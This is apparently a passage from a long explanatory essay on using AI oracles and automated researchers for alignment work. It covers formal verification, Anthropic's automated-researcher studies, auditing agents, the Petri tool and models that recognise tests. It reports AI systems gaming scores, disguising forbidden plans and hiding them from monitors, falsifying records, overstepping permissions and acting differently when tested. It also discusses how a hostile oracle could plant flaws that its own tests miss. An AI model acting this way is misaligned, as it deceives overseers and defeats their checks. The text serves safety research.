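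One reader suggested using two arbiters written differently. If each has a 50% chance of containing a hole that Hal can exploit, and the holes are unrelated, there is only a 25% chance that Hal can fool both. Someone else answered that people could never be confident the holes were unrelated, which is the same difficulty they face when comparing several oracles' answers.

Hal might also refuse to cooperate. One reader compared Hal to an inventor who is locked up by a dictator to build a superweapon and fakes progress while planning an escape. Christiano's box prevents this, because nobody sees Hal's work in progress and the box destroys Hal after a fixed time. But Hal can still return nothing. Another reader thought this might be Hal's best option, since people might then try a similar AI with more resources, and that AI might get what Hal wanted.

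Christiano later added that friendliness wasn't the core of his post, and that the box would work for any problem whose answer a program can check. If the problem has only one correct answer, Hal can't influence people by choosing among answers. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, his December 2010 follow-up, replaces Hal with a brilliant genie that hates humanity and can speak only through a filter. The owner can program the filter to do anything to the genie's messages. Asking such a genie for an AI design is a bad idea, because a huge number of designs could satisfy any specification people know how to write, and the genie would choose among them.

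### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, gave the idea a general form under the name "guaranteed safe AI", which they defined as AI with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a specification, a world model and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it does. The guarantee doesn't depend on how people produce or contain the AI, so an oracle could design it.

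Dalrymple and colleagues rank different versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Here are some of them:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | A panel of people judges the AI by intuition | Handwritten rules for a limited property | A complete statement of everything people want, in every context |
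| Verifier | A few improvised tests | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's responses | A proof, or a proven limit on the chance of failure |

The method suits narrow tasks best. For example, people can ask an AI to translate a program from C into Rust, and specify that the new program must behave like the old one and be free of certain security holes. The world model then only has to cover what inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. Other suitable tasks include designing a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that provably no one can log into without the right credentials.

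The proposal for a household robot is much less precise. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which no computer can check until someone defines harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. People could replace "harm" with something measurable that usually accompanies it, but a powerful optimizer may find ways to harm people that the measure misses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI criticize draft specifications and look for situations that two drafts would classify differently. An oracle could do this useful work without designing anything.

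### A design that meets its specification and still does harm

The paperclip factory shows how a proven design can go wrong. The machine that cleans and coats the wire produces up to 20 liters of poisonous waste an hour, which goes into a 100-liter tank. The manufacturer asks the oracle for a control program that makes as many paperclips as possible. His only safety rule is that the tank must never overflow.

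The oracle returns this design. At the start of each hour, the program reads the level in the tank. If the level is above 80 liters, the program opens a drain and empties the tank. Then the machine runs for an hour.

The proof is short. Let $x$ be the level after the check and $w$ the waste from the next hour. Then $x \le 80$ and $w \le 20$, so

$$x + w \le 80 + 20 = 100$$

The checker passes the proof, and the tank never overflows. But every few hours the program drains the tank into a river, which poisons the river. The specification didn't mention the river. A design that waited for a truck to collect the waste would also have met the rule but made fewer paperclips.

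The manufacturer adds a rule that waste may leave the tank only by truck. In the new design, the machine stops whenever the level is above 80 liters and waits for the truck. The same proof works, and the specification is now good enough.

The world model can still be wrong. Suppose a new supplier delivers greasier wire, and cleaning it produces 30 liters of waste an hour. If the 100-liter tank already contains 80 liters at the start of an hour, 10 liters spill onto the floor by the end. The proof is valid, but it relies on the assumption that an hour's waste would be at most 20 liters.

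Next, the level sensor sticks at 60. The tank holds 95 liters, but the program reads 60 and lets the machine run. The program is doing what the proof described, but the proof covered only the number that the program reads. The manufacturer assumed that this number was the true level.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer to each problem. For the specification, people can choose a rule that is stricter than necessary but easy to check, such as giving the machine no drain at all. For the world model, they can include their uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and the design provably meets the specification within the model, the specification holds in the real world for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

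$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

A year has 8,760 hours, so if $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000 per hour, the proof guarantees only a 42% chance of a year without an overflow. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, it guarantees a 99% chance. A proof about a machine that runs for years therefore guarantees little unless the world model is extremely reliable.

People are especially hard to model. A world model can list everything someone might do, rather than predict exactly what they will do, and the proof must then cover every case. The second factory design meets this requirement for the truck driver, because the tank doesn't overflow however late the truck arrives.

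Some critics doubt that anyone could model the world well enough for a powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AIs are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such AIs are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But people need a model they can audit, and they may be unable to read an accurate model inside an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues make a stronger argument when they add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing these assumptions down at least lets people examine them.

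For hardware, they suggest building systems from parts that each have their own proof, including sensors that reveal tampering. This matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Backup parts also help, most of all when their failures are independent. Two sensors that each fail in one hour out of 1,000 would then fail together in one hour out of a million. But if the same sludge clogs both, the second sensor adds almost no protection.

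### What this work had delivered by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds such research through its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple initially directed. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

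General AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, so ARIA canceled a stage of the program that would have paid a team to develop specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he now expected ordinary leading models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that stage into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

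Nora Ammann, another of the 2024 authors, was the program's director by May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the program would begin with cybersecurity instead. The agency's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations.

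There is good evidence that proofs work for this kind of software. In an earlier American military program, attackers made sustained attempts to break into real systems with formally verified parts, including a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. The main limitation was the human effort needed to write proofs for larger systems, and AI can now reduce that effort.

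Proofs had therefore made some software components much safer by 2026, but that is very different from proving that a general-purpose AI is safe. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine most carefully. People who receive a proof also need to know that it's about the system they are using.

### Asking for a training method instead

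People who can't write a specification for a safe AI can still ask an oracle for a better way to train one, then try the method on a small model. The trial gives them evidence that the method helped in the cases they measured, but not proof that it works in others.

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers (AARs) show how well AI can develop such methods. The April 2026 study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weaker model stands for people, and the stronger model for a future AI that is more capable than they are.

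The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{best possible student} - \text{teacher}}$$

Say the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If a method gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels, it recovers three quarters of the gap, for a score of 0.75.

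The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher and student models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters respectively. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine AARs, based on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

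The researchers then applied the two best methods to tasks the AARs had not worked on. Anthropic reports that the top method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's existing opinions, which were much less accurate for code.

The success didn't carry over to a full-size model. Wen and colleagues tried another of the AARs' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels using the strong model's preferences. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The strong model's preferences on the new data were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspected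 that they had asked for them in too simple a way. Although they tested only one method, they concluded that AARs tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The AARs also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, AARs ran the code to see whether it worked. Others discovered hidden labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They recommend testing AARs' methods on new datasets.

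### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AARs based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, obeying instructions hidden in data, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

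Five AARs worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores and tried again. They couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another AI read their code before each run to enforce this.

For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

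$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method makes no progress on any one test, its combined score is zero.

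The AARs made progress on all ten failures. The share closed ranged from 26% to 96%, according to Anthropic. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the AARs never saw. The researchers then used the scores from that test to pick one leading method per failure and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains remained. The methods also did better than no treatment in nearly every comparison using Petri, an automated audit based on simulated conversations. Having several tests was important because the gains did not generalize when AARs worked to improve only one.

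As a side effect, the winning methods all lowered scores on a test of following exact instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the ten failures. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but they tested each ability with 200 or 300 questions, so they could reliably detect only large losses. The drops in instruction following were small enough to pass this check, though a company might not accept them in a product.

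### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. Each had at least a year of experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AARs took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

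The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the AARs could revise theirs repeatedly. The AARs' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, each measured with some noise, so its score is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look roughly 8 points better than it was.

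The figures for deception can also mislead, because they compare the AARs' best methods with the average human proposal. The AARs' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

In another experiment, the researchers started 30 AAR runs from the human ideas and let the AARs in 30 other runs choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both groups read the same human research first, so this doesn't show that human ideas were useless. For sycophancy, 98% of the AARs' methods were versions of one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

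### A weaker model improving a stronger one

The AARs in the main experiments were far more capable than the models they trained. If people want AI to help align its successors, a weaker model will have to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve, one that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

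Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It worked on all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had spent the 60 hours trying to raise that particular score. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model normally goes through before release. A gap of two points on the index is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

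### Cheating in the August study

After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the AARs' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, an AAR trained the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that copied the format of a test and tried to hide this from the monitor. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

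Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The researchers never reported a method as a winner if it came from cheating. But the monitor could catch AARs partly because they wrote down what they were doing, and the researchers warn that future models may be harder to monitor.

### What the studies suggest about an oracle

Unlike an oracle, the AARs ran their own experiments. But in the August study they began each attempt by writing a short paper describing the method, the reasons for it and the data it would use, before they had any results. A laboratory could get such papers from an oracle and read them to decide which methods to try.

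The oracle would probably need to see how its designs performed in tests. During the April project, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The AARs that worked from this pool made much less progress than those that developed ideas as they went along, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. This evidence comes from the team's development notes, not a full experiment, but it suggests that an oracle's first proposal would often be disappointing.

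In August, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the AARs' setup for the sycophancy work. When the AARs couldn't read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%. Without the survey of earlier research, it fell from 29% to 21%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. The researchers ran each version only once, so the numbers are rough, but they are encouraging for confinement. An oracle with a good library and regular reports from the laboratory might do this work without a connection to the outside world.

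Using an oracle would be slower than using the AARs, which had a limit of two days. If staff read and ran one proposal an hour, eight hours a day, 150 proposals would take about 19 working days. But people would see every proposal before any code ran. They would also decide how often to repeat each experiment, so the oracle couldn't keep training the same model until it got a lucky score, which was the most common kind of cheating in August. An oracle could still cheat in the other ways, by disguising a banned plan or imitating a test, because both require only words.

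The difference in speed would matter less for harder problems. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only after an AI has worked for days. If an experiment takes five days, an hour of human reading beforehand adds less than 1% to the time.

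## Asking for tests of other AI designs and verdicts on them

People may already have an AI design, from their own engineers or another company, and ask an oracle whether the design is safe. The oracle has less influence over the result than when it supplies the design, but it can still do great harm by approving a dangerous one.

Suppose a laboratory has designed an AI to manage a hospital's medicines. The AI orders drugs, records deliveries and warns pharmacists about shortages. Its training rewards it for every delivery it records on time. The laboratory could ask an oracle to review the design, write tests for it, simulate it, or just say whether it is safe.

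If the staff ask for a review, the oracle might reply that the AI's reward depends on the record of a delivery rather than the delivery itself, so the AI could earn it by recording deliveries that never came. Anyone who can read the code can confirm this in minutes, but a reply that the oracle found no flaws would give the staff nothing specific to check.

If the staff ask the oracle for tests, it might suggest canceling a delivery without telling the AI being tested, then looking at what that AI records. The staff run this test themselves, so they don't have to take the result on trust. They can also check the test by training one AI to fake deliveries and another to report honestly, then seeing whether the test can distinguish them. But they can't check that the tests together cover every way the AI could go wrong.

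If the staff ask for a simulation, the oracle runs the AI in an imaginary hospital for a thousand simulated years and returns a log of what happened. The staff can give the AI some inputs from the log and confirm that it responds as the log shows. It is much harder to confirm that the imaginary hospital has the same strikes, epidemics and careless pharmacists as a real one.

If researchers ask for a verdict and the oracle replies "safe", the answer contains nothing to check. They can only look at how well the oracle has judged designs whose flaws they already knew. An answer of "unsafe" is more useful, because they can ask for the reason and then look for the flaw.

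### Simulating an AI that may recognize the simulation

The most direct way to predict what an AI will do is to run a copy and watch it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described two problems with this in section 5.1 of their 2012 paper. An AI that infers it is in a simulation may behave well until somebody releases it, and may also try to influence the oracle's answer.

Suppose the hospital AI has a hidden goal. If it can't tell simulations from reality, and people run 999 simulations for every release, it has to treat each day as 99.9% likely to be a test. It would then have a strong reason to behave well in the real hospital too. But it might recognize the simulations because the patients' names all come from the same short list. It could also wait for evidence that would take too much computation to fake, such as the factors of a number too large for the oracle to factor.

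The AI being tested can influence the oracle's answer because the oracle has to examine the AI's outputs to report on them. Those outputs could include arguments for releasing the AI, or text that exploits a fault in the oracle. Language models have a similar weakness when they follow instructions hidden in a document they are supposed to summarize. Simulating a dangerous AI also means running it, so the oracle's box has to contain both the oracle and that AI.

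Testing also raises an ethical worry. To find out how the AI treats patients in pain, the oracle might simulate patients in so much detail that they feel pain. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". Testing 1,000 designs in 1,000 scenarios with 100 patients each would involve 100 million simulated patients. The AI under test might also have feelings. Nobody knows how much detail it takes to create a mind. Simulating patients in less detail would be a sensible precaution, but it would also make it easier for the AI to recognize the simulation.

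An oracle can avoid some of these problems by reasoning about a design without running it, much as a programmer can tell that a loop never ends by reading the code.

### Why no tester can judge every program

Reasoning about programs has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, such as never sending a false report, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

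To see why, suppose there were a perfect tester for false reports. Take any program $P$ and write a new program that works like this:

1. It runs $P$ and discards anything $P$ prints.
2. If $P$ ever finishes, it sends a false report.

The new program is safe exactly when $P$ runs forever. The tester could therefore find out whether any given program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so an oracle running on a computer can't do it either.

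The usual reply is that people don't have to judge every program. They can consider only designs that come with a proof of safety, like the second control program for the paperclip factory's waste tank, but then they will reject some safe designs. For example, a program might search for positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for some whole number $n$ above 2, and send a false report if it finds any. The program is safe because no such numbers exist, but a tester that requires a proof would have had to reject it until 1995, when Andrew Wiles published a proof of this.

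For a neural network, size is often a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A language model always takes a limited number of steps to produce its next word, so people could in principle try every input. But if the model reads 1,000 word fragments at a time, from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible inputs is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

Nobody could try them all, and nobody can yet prove a general-purpose model safe, so a laboratory has to rely on tests that are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each of the company's methods falls short.

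### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose 10% of the designs that reach an oracle are safe. The oracle passes 95% of the safe ones and 5% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 designs, it passes 95 of the 100 safe ones and 45 of the 900 unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a design is safe if it passes is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{95}{140} \approx 68\%$$

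So about a third of the approved designs are unsafe, even though the oracle correctly judges 95% of safe designs and 95% of unsafe ones. If only 1% of designs were safe to begin with, an approved design would have a 16% chance of being safe.

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. About 90 of the 95 safe designs pass again, but only about 2 of the 45 unsafe ones do. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 140 designs pass again and the second test adds no information.

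| Result | Chance that the design is safe |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% |
| Passes one test | 68% |
| Passes a second test that always agrees with the first | 68% |
| Passes a second test that catches half of the unsafe designs the first one missed | 80% |
| Passes a second, independent test | 98% |

Language models share many of their errors, so two AI testers would probably fall somewhere between the extremes.

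The laboratory also has to know the error rates. It can estimate them by planting flaws in designs and counting how many of those designs the oracle passes. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though, and a design from a hostile AI may have a flaw chosen to escape this oracle. If half of the unsafe designs passed instead of 5%, a design that passed would have only a 17% chance of being safe.

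### How well AI finds planted flaws

Anthropic has measured how well AI can find flaws that researchers planted in other models. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents for this work.

One agent, an investigator, had to find a goal that researchers had trained a model to keep secret, a challenge they had earlier given to teams of people. The agent could question the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal activity. It found the goal in only 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to stick to an early theory. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick out the right answer.

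Another agent wrote tests for behaviors that researchers named, such as sycophancy. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. An oracle could write such tests and leave the staff to run them, so it wouldn't need to act on anything itself.

The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations with a model at once, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but only by collecting many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the missed behaviors included two of the most dangerous, deliberately weak research and code written to pass particular tests. Three misses are too few to establish a pattern, but both flaws can look like ordinary mediocre work, so they may well be harder to find by talking to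 a model.

If such an agent finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose half of all models had a hidden goal, and the agent never raised a false alarm. If one run found nothing, the chance of a hidden goal would fall only from 50% to 47%. If the pooled search found nothing, it would fall to 37%.

These success rates may also fail to carry over to other models. The researchers developed the investigator on the same challenge they used to score it, and planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors, to compare auditing tools more widely.

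Auditing works better on a model that doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to conceal it. The pair identified all three and did not accuse either of the harmless models. The researchers conclude that their usual audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. A careful saboteur is harder to catch, and a hostile designer would be more likely to supply one.

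### Petri

Petri, the audit tool that researchers also used to check the AARs' training methods, automates more of the process. A person writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then carries on a conversation with the target model, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target tries to use. A judge model scores the conversation for deception and other bad behavior. Anthropic released the first version in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions and results for 14 leading models.

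An oracle could write the seed instructions or judge the finished conversations. The auditor acts more like an agent, because a program passes each of the auditor's messages straight to the target without anyone reading it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions in January, for a total of 181. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran every target model through all 181. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each of the resulting 362 conversations per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out because it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned.

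The scores are better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe. Anthropic notes that their absolute size depends on how many of the situations offer a chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* also points out that the auditor invents different data and users each time, so two runs of the same scenario aren't easy to compare.

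*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that an independent non-profit was taking over Petri's development. The third version, released at the same time, has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target model with the standing instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* explains that a model can often tell from artificial details that it is being tested, and that researchers then no longer see how it behaves in general.

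OpenAI uses auditing agents too, and gives them a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. People can examine findings like these one by one, as they could the flaw in the hospital AI's reward.

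### Models that recognize tests

The 2012 worry about an AI that recognizes its simulation now applies to ordinary tests of language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

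Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. OpenAI examined a part of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests. Over the course of this training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

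A model can also suspect that it is being tested and not say so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of conversations in its main behavioral tests. It did so most often in situations where a wrong verdict would matter most, such as an attempt to shut it down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

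Recognizing a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't always. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment in which researchers weakened the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behavior depended on detecting signs that the situation might not be real.

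OpenAI found the opposite pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in roughly similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference.

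A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Someone who asks an oracle for tests should also ask what the tested AI is likely to think each test is for, then look for evidence of this in the tested AI's written reasoning.

Training a model to do well on the tests can hide the problem. In a scenario where o3 could falsify records, it did so in 95.2% of attempts at the end of its abilities training and in 0.7% at its release. Over the same period, reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The OpenAI researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

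### Making tests harder to recognize

Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't help much. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models still doubted it when their instructions said so, and that they became more suspicious when the text sounded like an AI researcher had written it. An oracle that learned about testing from research papers might write tests in this style, so its users should ask it to write like ordinary customers.

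Petri 2.0 has a separate check that screens each message from the auditor and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Its developers also added ordinary details to the seed instructions. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were in a test. But they also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models never noticed them and got the same good score as models that noticed and resisted.

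Real materials also make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The share of tests that passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, combining the method behind Dish with repeated criticism and rewriting of the auditor's messages tripled the equivalent figure.

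OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes another approach, in which researchers use real conversations to see how a new model would respond, and predict from this how often it will misbehave after release. The method generally predicted better than traditional tests. People can also compare each prediction with what happens later to find out how reliable the tester is. An oracle could make the same kind of forecast, and its owners could score it in the same way. But the forecast covers the ways people have already used earlier models, and the hospital AI would do a job that no AI had done before.

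Even when a simulation is based on real conversations, the AI being tested can detect it if an invented tool result contradicts an earlier one. An oracle might be better than current auditors at avoiding such contradictions, but the AI it tests might also be better at noticing them.

Tests of this kind still provide some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. It also found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. This makes the good result less convincing, although a model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends relying less on tests before release, and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. An oracle could help monitor them by reading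 the records, much as Scientist AI is supposed to guard other systems.

### Keeping the designer away from the tests

If an oracle has supplied a design, asking the same oracle to write the tests is convenient, since it already knows how the design works. But a hostile oracle could include a flaw and then write tests that miss it. In the earlier example, every unsafe design would pass, instead of 5% of them. The chance that a design is safe after passing would be

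$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 9.5\%$$

which is slightly lower than before the test.

An honest oracle can cause the same problem by overlooking something. Suppliers sometimes replace a drug with another that has a similar name. If the oracle doesn't account for this, its hospital AI design won't handle such replacements, and its tests won't include them. The design will pass every test, and the staff may take this as strong evidence that it works.

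In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers thought the only reason to build a friendly oracle was to have it immediately review the plans for a friendly AI that could act. The oracle might contain the same bugs as the plans, but a bug that would be disastrous in an acting AI might do little harm in an oracle, which could then point it out.

An oracle that shares a bug with the AI design it reviews could still recognize the mistake if the bug affects only how an AI carries out its decisions. The review would fail if the bug was in the AI's understanding of what is good. Suppose the builders have taught both machines that people are happy whenever they smile. The oracle would find nothing wrong with a plan for an AI that makes everyone smile. A shared bug could also affect the oracle's ability to reason about bugs. The review is therefore more reliable for ordinary engineering faults than for mistakes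 about values, which worried Yudkowsky most.

The staff could instead get their tests from a different oracle, or write them without one. The designing oracle should not see the tests, and its owners should limit how many designs it can submit. If each unsafe design has an independent 5% chance of passing, submitting 20 gives a 64% chance that at least one is approved. Detailed failure reports would raise that chance further, because the oracle could use them to work out what the tests check. The staff can give it a few tests to learn from and keep the rest for the final decision.

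AI companies have begun to separate these roles. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic said it gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that the industry would see the results as neutral. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported the same day that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

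Hiring outside testers reduces the risk that testers will approve a model because they profit from its release. It does less to prevent shared blind spots if the testers all use the same AI to write their tests, particularly if the company also used that AI to build the model.
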